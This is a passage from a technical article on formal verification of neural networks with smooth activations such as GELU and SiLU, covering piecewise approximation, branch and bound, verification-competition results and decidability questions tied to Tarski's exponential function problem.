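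These models also lacked full normalisation. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which requires squaring each entry's distance from the mean. If that distance can be either positive or negative, the best linear lower bound on its square that never goes below zero is zero itself. If many entries are like this, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small, and dividing by it makes the upper bound on the output very large. Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division and only subtracted the mean. With standard LayerNorm, the certified radius of the one-layer Yelp model was 0.13% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 48% for the modified version. The change lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 91.5%. Liu and colleagues' models used the same modification.

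## Can the branches be restored by cutting smooth functions into pieces?

Linear bounds fit a smooth function better over narrower input ranges, so a verifier can cut the range into pieces, bound each piece separately and combine the results. It can fix the pieces in advance, which replaces the model with a piecewise linear copy that has paths like those of a ReLU network. Or it can make cuts during a proof, wherever the bounds are too loose.

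### How many pieces a smooth unit needs

Suppose we replace a curve f between a and b with the chord that joins its two endpoints. To find the error at a point z in between, consider

$$G(t) = f(t) - \mathrm{chord}(t) - K\,(t-a)(t-b),$$

and choose the constant K so that G(z) = 0. G is then zero at a, z and b. A smooth function must have a flat point between any two of its zeros, so G′ is zero at least twice and G″ at least once, at some point ξ. Since the chord is straight, this means f″(ξ) = 2K, and therefore

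$$f(z) - \mathrm{chord}(z) = \tfrac12 f''(\xi)\,(z-a)(z-b).$$

On a piece of width h, the product (z − a)(z − b) is largest in size at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. The error is therefore at most

$$\frac{h^2\,\max|f''|}{8}.$$

Keeping the error below e over a range of width R therefore requires about R·√(max|f″|/(8e)) equal pieces. |f″| is largest at zero, where it is about 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU.

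A product of two variables needs a grid of squares, each cut along its diagonal into two triangles, with one plane per triangle. The error is largest at the middle of the diagonal, where it is a quarter of the square's area. For inputs between −4 and 4, the counts are:

| Largest error | GELU pieces | SiLU pieces | Triangles for a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 64 | 32,258 |
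| 0.0001 | 253 | 200 | 320,000 |

Making the error ten times smaller takes about three times as many pieces for a curve, but ten times as many for a product.

For inputs beyond ±4, GELU is within 0.00013 of ReLU, so the lines 0 and z can approximate it there. SiLU differs from ReLU by 0.07 at ±4 and comes within 0.001 only beyond ±9.1. Approximating SiLU to within 0.001 for all inputs takes about 145 equal pieces plus the two outer lines.

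There are ways to economise. If the pieces are wider where the curve is straighter, about 32 are enough for GELU instead of 80. For products, we can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14\bigl[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\bigr],$$

which replaces the grid with two squares of a single variable. Each needs 127 pieces for an error of 0.001, so 254 pieces do the work of 32,258 triangles. However, any piece of one square can occur with many pieces of the other, so a search through all combinations still has thousands of cases for each product.

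### Combinations in a language model

Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 32 blocks, each with a SwiGLU layer of 14,336 SiLU units, so every token passes through 458,752 of these units. If they were ReLU units with two pieces each, the number of possible combinations of pieces for one token would have about 138,000 digits. With 64 pieces per unit it would have about 829,000 digits, and with 80 pieces about 873,000. One unit with 80 pieces allows as many combinations as about 6.3 ReLU units.

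The products add many more. The SwiGLU layers contain one per SiLU unit. In attention, each block has 32 heads with keys and values of length 128, so it performs 4,096 multiplications to score each pair of positions and another 4,096 to mix the values. Over 32 blocks and all the pairs in a 1,000-token prompt, this comes to about 131 billion products.

Most combinations of pieces will be impossible, as in a ReLU network, and a verifier usually considers only a small range of inputs. But small ranges help ReLU more. If a pre-activation stays between 0.4 and 1.2, a ReLU unit is on throughout and needs no branch, while a piecewise approximation of GELU with pieces 0.1 wide still has eight pieces on that range.

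### Why a proof about the copy is not enough

The copy is a different function, so a property can hold for it and fail for the original. For example, the copy of GELU with 80 equal pieces has corners at multiples of 0.1, and its lowest value is −0.1695, at z = −0.8. The copy's output therefore never falls below −0.1697, but GELU's does, reaching −0.16997 near z = −0.75.

A proof about the piecewise copy also applies to the original function if it accounts for the error between them. If the copy never differs from GELU by more than 0.001, a proof that the copy stays above −0.1695 shows that GELU stays above −0.1705. For a whole network, we need a bound on how much the copy and the original can differ at the last layer.

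Let F be one layer of the original and F̃ its copy, and suppose they differ by at most e when they receive the same input. The copied layer actually receives x̃, which already differs from the original's x by up to E. The Lipschitz constant L of the layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. We can split the new difference into two parts:

$$\|\tilde F(\tilde x)-F(x)\| \le \|\tilde F(\tilde x)-F(\tilde x)\| + \|F(\tilde x)-F(x)\| \le e + L\,E.$$

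After n layers with the same constants, the difference is at most

$$e\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

For 32 layers this is 32e if L = 1, about 201e if L = 1.1, and about 4.3 billion times e if L = 2. L = 2 is a plausible worst-case bound for a block with a residual connection, because copying the input contributes 1 to L and the rest of the block can add another 1 even if it never increases distances. Guaranteeing a final difference below 0.1 would then require an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer. Even if a layer's error were no larger than that of a single SiLU unit, each unit would need about 414,000 pieces.

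A layer's error can be much larger than a unit's. If each of the 14,336 SiLU units in a block is off by 0.001, is multiplied by 1 in SwiGLU, and has output weights of about 0.02, then the errors could add up to 0.29 in a single coordinate.

These figures assume that every error points in the worst direction and that every layer amplifies it as much as possible. A verifier can get a tighter bound by treating each unit as its copy plus an unknown number between −0.001 and 0.001, and bounding the output over all these numbers together. This accounts for partial cancellation between layers, but it brings back the looseness of bound propagation in deep networks.

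### Attention needs a limited range

For attention, the calculation above may not even start, because L can be infinite. Let three tokens be the numbers c, −c and 0, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The last token's scores are all zero, so it gives every token a weight of one third and outputs 0. If we move the last token slightly, its weights shift towards one of the distant tokens, and its output changes at the rate

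$$\frac{2c^2+1}{3}.$$

This is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, and it grows without limit as c increases. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An error bound for a copy of attention therefore requires a limit on the size of the inputs.

Normalisation provides such a limit. In Llama 3 8B each vector has 4,096 entries, so RMSNorm produces vectors of length at most 64 before it applies the learned factors. The constant is therefore finite but not necessarily small, because the rate above grows with the square of the inputs, and 64² is 4,096. RMSNorm can also stretch differences between very short vectors by a factor of up to 1/√ε (about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵). A useful bound needs the much narrower ranges that occur around a particular input.

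### Verifying with a piecewise linear copy

A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints on real numbers and on/off variables, can search the copy for a violation of the property. The simplest encoding gives each piece an on/off variable and requires exactly one to be on. The variable that is on restricts the pre-activation to its piece and the output to the corresponding line. Numbering the pieces in binary reduces the on/off variables per GELU unit from 80 to seven. To cover the original function too, the encoding lets the output lie anywhere within 0.001 of the line.

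This restores a form of branching, because the solver chooses a piece for each unit much as symbolic execution chooses a side of each if-statement. But with seven on/off variables per unit, a model with as many units as Llama 3 8B would need about 3.2 million of them per token for the activation functions alone. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, according to its developers in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

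Counterexample-guided refinement avoids making all the pieces at the start. It begins with a coarse approximation, including a margin for its error, and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds. If the solver finds one, the verifier runs it through the original network. If the original network also violates the property on that input, the property is false. Otherwise, the approximation was too loose there, so the verifier refines it at that point and runs the solver again.

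Wu and colleagues applied this idea to networks with sigmoid units in 2022. In a comparison on 100 images of digits, Shi and colleagues noticed that Wu's method had reportedly verified 96 images for one nine-layer network, although an attack showed that at most 92 were verifiable. They concluded that the result was probably not fully valid. An approximation is only safe if its error bounds and their implementation are correct.

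Two benchmarks described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the difference between copies with an error margin and copies without one. LinearizeNN checks a set of linear models against a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. For each linear model, the verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a given margin of the model's output throughout a region of inputs. This bound lets a proof about the linear models apply to the network. Six tools settled all 60 queries, confirming 59 and refuting one, although one of the six, SobolBox, relies on sampling and does not give rigorous proofs. The problem has only four inputs, so a verifier can also divide the input range itself into small boxes.

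The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor drone. Its designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's smooth equations of motion, which leaves ReLU as the only nonlinearity. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs apply to the ReLU approximation, and extending them to the smooth equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

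### Cutting during the proof

Most pieces of a fixed copy are wasted on units that hardly affect a given query. Branch and bound cuts only when necessary. It starts with ordinary bound propagation over the full range. If the bound is too loose, it cuts the range of one pre-activation in two and bounds each resulting subproblem separately. It discards any subproblem in which the property holds and keeps cutting the others. The property is proved once no subproblems remain.

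One cut makes a large difference in the GELU network that approximates the larger of two inputs. With both inputs between 0 and 4, a single pass gave an upper limit of 6.17, although the true maximum is 4. The main source of error was the line ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2, which had to cover the first unit for all values of x₁ − x₂ between −4 and 4. If we cut this range at zero, we can use a better line on each side:

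- Where x₁ ≥ x₂, GELU(x₁ − x₂) is at most x₁ − x₂, so f ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ + 0.17 = x₁ + 0.17.
- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, GELU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 0, so f ≤ x₂ + 0.17.

The limit is 4.17 on both sides, which proves that f stays below 5. The remaining excess comes from the line for the third unit, and further cuts can reduce it.

Verifiers can also cut the inputs instead of the units. This works for any function and suits problems with few inputs, such as the aircraft controller. A small colour image with 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create about 10⁹²⁵ subproblems. For inputs this large, verifiers generally cut inside the network.

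### Why cutting ReLU ends and cutting GELU may not

A ReLU unit needs at most one cut. As Shi and colleagues point out, it is exactly linear on either side of zero, so cutting there leaves no relaxation error. Once the verifier has cut every undecided unit, each subproblem has a single activation pattern, which a linear program can solve exactly. The process is finite, though it may require up to 2ᴺ subproblems for N units.

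A GELU unit is still curved after a cut, only over a shorter range. Consider the function

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z)-z,$$

which is zero for every z, and suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds zero when z lies between −1 and 1. If ReLU replaces GELU, one cut at zero is enough. For positive z the formula becomes z − 0 − z, for negative z it becomes 0 − (−z) − z, and both are exactly zero.

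With GELU, the best upper line for the first term on any piece is the chord, which lies strictly above the curve between its endpoints, so the guaranteed limit is always greater than zero. If the range is cut into 20 equal pieces, the verifier can prove a limit of 0.001, and with 200 pieces it can prove 0.00001, but it can't prove zero with any finite number. This kind of verifier can therefore run forever on a true property. If the property holds with some margin, fine enough cuts can in principle bring the error below that margin, though there may be far too many subproblems to handle. None of this settles whether some other method could answer every query.

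Cutting a ReLU unit at zero separates two branches already in the network, but a GELU unit computes zΦ(z) on both sides of any cut, so its branches exist only in the proof. A verifier may cut the same GELU unit at a different point for another input, or not at all. Each subproblem still has something like a path condition, namely the ranges to which the verifier has confined the pre-activations. But the network is not affine within those ranges, so the verifier can only bound it with affine functions.

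### Where GenBaB cuts

GenBaB (Shi et al., 2024) extends branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions and is now part of α,β-CROWN. For each subproblem, it must choose a unit and where to cut that unit's range.

GenBaB measures the area between the lower and upper lines on each side of a possible cut, and picks the point that makes the total area smallest. The best point is often not the midpoint. For a sine unit whose input lies between −2 and 3, the midpoint is 0.5, but GenBaB cuts at 1.52, close to the top of the wave. If a number feeds several nonlinear functions, GenBaB adds up the areas for all of them.

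Searching for the best point at every cut would take too long, so GenBaB prepares a table of the best points before verification begins. For a function of one variable, the table covers all ranges with endpoints between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, which is about a million combinations and takes up 4 MB. A product has two ranges and therefore four endpoints, so even with coarser steps of 0.1 its table requires about 100 million combinations and 800 MB. On one older graphics card, preparing the table took 82 seconds for a GELU network and 746 seconds for a vision transformer, an image classifier that applies attention to patches of the image. GenBaB can reuse a table for any number of queries about the same model.

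Cutting also reduces error less for products than for GELU units. Halving the range of a GELU unit divides its error by about four, but halving the range of one factor in a product only halves the product's error. Dividing that error by four requires halving the ranges of both factors, which creates four subproblems instead of two.

### Which unit GenBaB cuts

Choosing the right unit to cut matters even more when there are thousands of candidates. The most reliable test would be to cut each one and rerun bound propagation, but this would use up the time available for the proof, so GenBaB estimates the result instead. During the initial pass, it saves linear bounds on each candidate's pre-activation in terms of the network's inputs. To test a cut, it recalculates the lines only for the functions that immediately follow the candidate, then uses the saved bounds to go directly back to the input.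 An earlier rule for ReLU networks discarded part of the linear expression instead of following it to the input, which made its estimates less precise.

After choosing a cut, GenBaB uses the new restriction in the bound. Suppose one half of the problem requires a pre-activation z to be at most p. The verifier can add β(z − p) to the function it is minimising, for any β ≥ 0. The added term is never positive in that half, so the minimum is still a valid lower bound, and a well-chosen β makes it tighter. To save time, GenBaB updates only the range of the unit it has just cut and keeps the original ranges for all the others, so later layers do not get the full benefit of each cut.

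### Results on GELU networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on the same image classifiers and hard images they had used to test adjusted lines, again with changes of up to 1/255. They allowed 300 seconds per image. They had trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a method that makes networks more robust to small changes.

For the four-layer GELU networks, the number of images verified out of 100 was:

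| Units per layer | No cuts | Basic cuts | With the new choice of unit | With the table as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

"Basic cuts" always cuts at the midpoint and chooses units by a version of the older rule. On the smallest network, the two improvements help about equally. On the largest, the full method does no better than basic cuts. A network with more units has more places to cut, and each bound takes more work to compute, so the time limit may allow too few cuts for a good choice to matter.

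Cuts also help less when the allowed change is larger. With networks of 100 units per layer, they raised the number verified from 39 to 65 when colour values could change by 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. Larger changes produce wider ranges, which need more cuts before the lines fit well. At 2/255, the gain was larger on a GELU network with convolutional layers and residual connections, which went from 24 to 74, than on any of the plain GELU networks.

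### Which cuts helped the transformers

Shi and colleagues also tested four small vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six heads. Cutting improved the results. For the model with one layer and three heads, it raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49, out of at most 67 that could be verified.

These transformers used ReLU in their feed-forward networks, however. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the test and allowed the verifier to cut only the ReLU units:

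| Layers, heads | No cuts | ReLU cuts only | All cuts | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Over the four models, cutting ReLU units raised the total from 22 to 235. Also allowing cuts in the exponentials, products and divisions added only seven more. Nearly all of the improvement came from branches the networks already had, so the jump from 1 to 49 is not evidence that cutting smooth functions makes attention easy to verify.

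Cuts in attention may still be useful despite this test. Shi and colleagues did not report results for cutting attention alone, and ReLU cuts may have been the quicker way to verify many of the same images. On three smaller attention models from Wei and colleagues' work on softmax bounds, cuts raised the number of digit images verified, out of 500, from 444 to 450 for the smallest model, from 388 to 455 for the middle one and from 176 to 232 for the largest. Wei and colleagues' specialised bounds had verified 206 images for the largest model without cuts, so better lines can help as much as a fair number of cuts.

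Cutting helped more clearly with other nonlinear functions. One benchmark uses a neural network to plan the output of power stations and checks the plan against the equations of the electricity grid, which contain sines, squares and products. GenBaB verified all 22 properties for which an attack found no counterexample. It verified 21 when it used the same rule for choosing units but cut only at ReLU units, and 16 when it made no cuts.

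### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In the annual competition, different verifiers attempt the same problems on hardware of equal cost. Its transformer benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Both use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages, so it is affine and avoids the division that is hard to bound linearly. The benchmark has 200 queries, again with changes of 1/255, and excludes the easiest images and those with known counterexamples. The time limit is 100 seconds.

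In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in the transformer benchmark, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The same year, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 queries on convolutional ReLU networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, also with a limit of 100 seconds. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but α,β-CROWN had about the same success rate on ReLU networks more than thirty times larger than the transformers. Llama 3 8B has around 100,000 times as many parameters as those transformers.

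Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on bound propagation combined with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. The runner-up, vibecheck, uses a similar combination. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The transformer benchmark also moved from the extended track to the regular one in 2026, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. Eight of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list entered it. But support for smooth functions is still uneven. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, currently handles only ReLU networks. PyRAT, which came third, accepts transformers and has its own bounds for softmax, but its developers describe cutting only inputs (on smaller problems) and ReLU units (on larger ReLU networks).

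## Can exact verification still be decided in principle?

Branch and bound can run forever on a true property of a GELU network, but another method might prove it. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finitely many steps, with no limit on how many.

Whether exact verification can be decided depends on the arithmetic needed to describe the network. Any query about a network can be written as a formula with one variable for each number the network computes and one constraint for each operation. Answering the query then means determining whether some choice of real numbers satisfies all the constraints, including the condition that the output violates the property. This problem becomes harder as the constraints go from sums to products to exponentials.

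### Linear and polynomial constraints

A ReLU unit with pre-activation b and output f satisfies "b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0", so linear constraints and choices between them are enough to describe a ReLU network. If a violation exists, its activation pattern is a short certificate, because given the pattern, a linear program can confirm the violation in polynomial time. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be checked quickly.

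Bollig shows that verification stays decidable for properties that mix "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every x₁, some x₂ makes the output at least 5". His proof uses automata, which are machines with finitely many states, rather than a list of paths. It writes real numbers in binary and builds an automaton that reads the digits of all the variables side by side and accepts exactly the combinations that satisfy the formula. Adding two numbers this way requires little memory beyond the carry. Each logical connective corresponds to an operation on automata, and an algorithm can check whether the final automaton accepts anything. Multiplying two variables would require unlimited memory, so this proof does not extend to attention.

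ReLU attention, RMSNorm and gated layers with ReLU lead to polynomial constraints, as explained earlier. Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that these are decidable too. His method, quantifier elimination, replaces a statement that some number exists with an equivalent statement that doesn't mention that number. For example, some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0. Removing the variables one at a time leaves only comparisons between known numbers.

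Tarski's method can settle cases in which the output comes arbitrarily close to a limit. In the earlier example of ReLU attention with two tokens between −2 and 2, the method can prove that the output on the path (on, off) approaches 2 but never reaches it. A verifier whose bounds always have some error can't prove this.

Exact verification can take a lot of computing time. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) notes that finding real solutions to polynomial constraints is NP-hard and lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, though an algorithm within that memory limit may still take exponential time. The paper is mainly about training, but its results about the underlying arithmetic apply equally to verification.

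### Sigmoid units and Tarski's problem

Tarski also asked whether the real numbers remain decidable when formulas may contain the exponential function, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is equivalent to verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common kind of unit.

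They illustrate one direction with a small network that has three inputs:

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_3),\quad f_3=\sigma(f_1-f_2),\quad y=4f_3.$$

The query asks whether y can lie between 1 and 2 when every input lies between 0 and 1. Only the sigmoid needs more than linear constraints. If b is its pre-activation, f₁ − f₂, multiplying out the fraction in its definition gives

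$$(e^{b}+1)\,f_3=e^{b}.$$

The whole query is now a set of equations and inequalities with an exponential, and an algorithm for Tarski's problem could decide it. The answer to this query is yes, because the input (0, 1, 0) gives 4σ(−1), or about 1.08. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues had already used this translation for sigmoid networks in *Verisig* (2018).

The other direction is harder, because a verification algorithm must be able to answer any question about exponentials. These questions can multiply two variables, whereas the layers in this kind of network multiply only by fixed weights. Isac and colleagues use logarithms, which turn products into sums. For x between 0 and 1, they obtain the logarithm from

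$$\ln x=\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x).$$

A query can use a unit's inverse by requiring the unit's output to equal x and then referring to its input. At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to ln 0.5.

The last term comes from NLReLU, a rarely used unit that computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Isac and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on this unit. So for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they show that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem, but not that it is equally hard.

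SwiGLU layers don't need the extra unit because they already multiply. Since SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a, two gated units can compute

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b-\mathrm{SiLU}(-a)\,b=ab.$$

They can also test whether a number u equals e^z. For any nonzero z, the equation

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)+u\,\mathrm{SiLU}(-z)=0$$

holds exactly when u = σ(z)/σ(−z), which is e^z. The query can handle z = 0 separately by requiring u = 1. A single SwiGLU layer with a constant input of 1, together with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, can therefore express any set of equations built from polynomials and exponentials. Hankala and colleagues note that an algorithm for deciding whether such equations have solutions would be enough to settle Tarski's full problem. If inputs may be any real numbers, verifying SwiGLU networks is thus exactly as hard as Tarski's problem.

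### Which parts of a transformer this covers

The translation also works for the other common parts of a transformer at a fixed prompt length. A SiLU unit with output y satisfies (e^z + 1)y = ze^z, and a softmax weight satisfies

$$a_i\sum_j e^{s_j}=e^{s_i}.$$

Attention scores, value mixing and RMSNorm only add polynomial constraints. The tanh version of GELU contains the constant √(2/π), but programs store it as a rounded decimal, which is rational, like the weights. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore decide every query about a transformer built from these parts.

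Solving Tarski's problem would not automatically settle verification for exact GELU, because GELU's gate Φ depends on the error function, an integral of e^(−t²) that has no formula in terms of algebra, exponentials and logarithms. This does not show that verification for exact GELU is undecidable.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee decidability. Sine is smooth, but Hankala and colleagues point out that adding it to polynomial arithmetic makes the arithmetic undecidable. A formula can define π as the zero of sine between 3 and 4, and whole numbers as the values of x for which sin(πx) = 0. It can therefore express the claim that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide such claims in general. Some transformers use sines to encode token positions, but at a fixed prompt length each position's sine is a constant, so this causes no difficulty.

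Hankala and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does apply to exact GELU. It covers functions whose values a program can enclose in arbitrarily narrow intervals, such as Φ. If strict inequalities built from these functions have a solution, a search will eventually find one. The search tries all rational points with increasing precision. This works because strict inequalities that hold at one point also hold nearby, so some rational point satisfies them. For example, if a GELU network's output can exceed 5, the search will eventually find an input that proves it.

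### Exact ties and Schanuel's conjecture

Suppose we want to prove that a network's output never exceeds 5 when each input lies in a fixed interval that includes its endpoints. If the maximum is above 5, a search for violations will find one. If it is below 5, branch and bound will prove the property once it has split the intervals finely enough. We can run both at once, and they both run forever only if the maximum is exactly 5. Such a tie is hard to recognise because a numerical calculation can show that two numbers differ but not that they are equal, since they might differ in a digit it has not yet reached.

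Known facts about e are enough to decide exact verification for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. Ivanov and colleagues note that the exponents in such a network are linear in the inputs, so a change of variable removes the exponentials and Tarski's method applies. For instance, with t = e^(−x), σ(2x) and σ(3x) become 1/(1 + t²) and 1/(1 + t³).

Their theorem requires the exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled input limits to be rational. They call their assumptions on the network mild, but a bias of 0.5 already violates this one, because e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q. A small change to the argument fixes the problem. If all weights, biases and limits are rational, every exponential constant is an integer power of e^(1/N) for some positive integer N. This number is transcendental, so a polynomial with integer coefficients equals zero there only if all its coefficients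 are zero. An algorithm can therefore recognise every tie by checking the coefficients.

Deeper networks can apply exponentials to the results of other exponentials, and polynomial equations relating such numbers are harder to rule out. Schanuel's conjecture, if proved, would provide the missing fact. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, state it for n complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. The conjecture is that at least n of the 2n numbers formed by these and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. Applied to 1 and e, it implies that no such equation relates e and e^e.

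Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof that leads to a simple algorithm. They show that, under the conjecture, every true statement in this arithmetic follows from a few kinds of axiom:

- The numbers obey the usual rules for addition, multiplication and order.
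- Every nonempty set that a formula can define has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound.
- The exponential function equals its own derivative and has the value 1 at zero.

The algorithm generates every possible proof from these axioms until it finds one that proves the statement or its negation. The axioms are true whether or not the conjecture is, so any answer the algorithm gives is correct. Only the guarantee that it always stops depends on the conjecture. The arithmetic could still be decidable if the conjecture were false, because Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture.

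Neither problem appears to have a published solution as of early December 2026. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described the decidability of exponential arithmetic as a conjecture, and in November D'Aquino and Eterović still assumed Schanuel's conjecture. On December 7, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and many other results in number theory with the AI model Claude. The results named in Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) do not include Schanuel's conjecture or Tarski's problem. Alpöge had so far released only the statements of the results, not the proofs.

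### Finitely many cells

No one has settled decidability, but Wilkie proved that the real numbers with the exponential function are o-minimal. This means that every set of real numbers a formula can define is a finite collection of points and intervals. Arithmetic with sine doesn't have this property, because sin x is positive on infinitely many separate intervals.

In higher dimensions, o-minimality implies that every definable set splits into finitely many cells. In the plane, a cell is a point, a piece of a curve, or a possibly unbounded region whose edges are continuous curves or vertical lines. For example, a unit that receives x₂ − SiLU(x₁) divides the plane into three cells: the SiLU curve, the region above it and the region below it.

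A transformer with SiLU, softmax and RMSNorm therefore divides its inputs into finitely many cells according to its answer, or according to the signs of its pre-activations. The answer can change only finitely many times along a straight line from one input vector to another. Wilkie later extended o-minimality to the Pfaffian functions, a wider class that includes the error function, so the same is true for exact GELU.

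Like ReLU paths, these cells are finite in number, but their boundaries can be curved and the network is generally not affine inside them, so linear programming can't finish the proof. Knowing that there are finitely many cells also doesn't provide a way to list them. A curve that just touches a line produces different cells from one that narrowly misses it. An algorithm that lists the cells must tell these cases apart, which again requires recognising exact ties.

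### Allowing a small error

Verification becomes decidable if we don't insist on an exact answer near a tie. For a small tolerance δ, we can ask the verifier to establish one of two statements:

- The output never exceeds 5 + δ.
- Some input makes the output exceed 5.

At least one is always true. If the maximum is at most 5, it is below 5 + δ by at least δ, so branch and bound eventually proves the first statement. If the maximum is above 5, the search for violations eventually proves the second. When the maximum lies between 5 and 5 + δ, either answer is acceptable, so the verifier never has to determine whether the maximum is exactly 5. This works for SiLU, softmax and exact GELU, provided the inputs lie in a bounded range.

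Ivanov and colleagues made this argument for sigmoid networks in a more general setting. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so they could represent each layer as a system that evolves over time and apply existing results on whether such a system can enter a given set of states. This question, called reachability, is decidable once every constraint is relaxed by a small rational amount.

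Isac and colleagues report that reachability with a tolerance is NP-complete for networks whose activation functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, which includes sigmoid and ReLU. They also show how to reduce other queries to the question of whether one output can be at least zero. To check whether two outputs a and b are both at least zero, for example, they add the output

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-b),$$

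which is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. However, they describe the tolerant question as whether the largest output is at least −ε. Read literally, this only moves the threshold, so exact ties would be as hard as before. A tolerance helps only if the verifier may give either answer in the range between the two thresholds.

For many purposes, the lost precision doesn't matter. A proof that a classifier's margin is at least 0.01 doesn't depend on whether the exact minimum is 0.0100001. But a tolerant verifier can't prove that two smooth networks compute exactly the same function, only that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

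### Arithmetic on a real machine

The results so far concern exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values, so a table with one entry per value can describe any activation function exactly. A verifier could in principle try every possible input, since there are finitely many, but Llama 3 8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁵¹⁰⁷ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

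The code that calculates a smooth function may also contain branches. A common method for e^x first writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r is small. It then approximates e^r with a polynomial and multiplies the result by 2ᵏ. Each value of k acts as a separate branch, and in 32-bit arithmetic fewer than 300 values give a result that is neither zero nor too large to store. The error function in fdlibm, a widely used mathematical library, uses if-statements to choose a formula based on the size of the input.

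A GELU unit therefore has a single path in real arithmetic but may have several when it runs on a machine. These branches depend on the library's implementation, and another library may branch at different inputs. Each branch typically computes a polynomial or a ratio of polynomials, with rounding after each operation, so the resulting functions aren't affine.

Rounding also invalidates some facts about real numbers that a proof may rely on. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the next number available is 2,050. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 2,048 unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 2,050. A network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds terms, so a proof about the running program must account for that order.

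Finite precision makes exact verification decidable, but not easier. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantised ReLU networks, which use a fixed number of bits for each number, is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of those bits. In exact arithmetic, verifying ReLU networks is only NP-complete.

### Prompts of any length

A fixed prompt length keeps the number of variables in a query finite. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders without that limit. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole input at once and, in their setting, accepts or rejects it. They asked whether an algorithm can determine if a given encoder accepts any input. Many verification questions take this form, because one can build an encoder that accepts exactly the inputs that violate a property.

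No algorithm can decide exact verification for every encoder in a class with hard attention, ReLU networks and position encodings that grow with input length. The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which a player must fill a triangle with tiles from a finite set of types, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Rules specify which tiles may be next to or above each other, and which must come first and last. The triangle can have any number of rows. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a puzzle has a solution, because successive rows can represent the steps of an arbitrary computer program.

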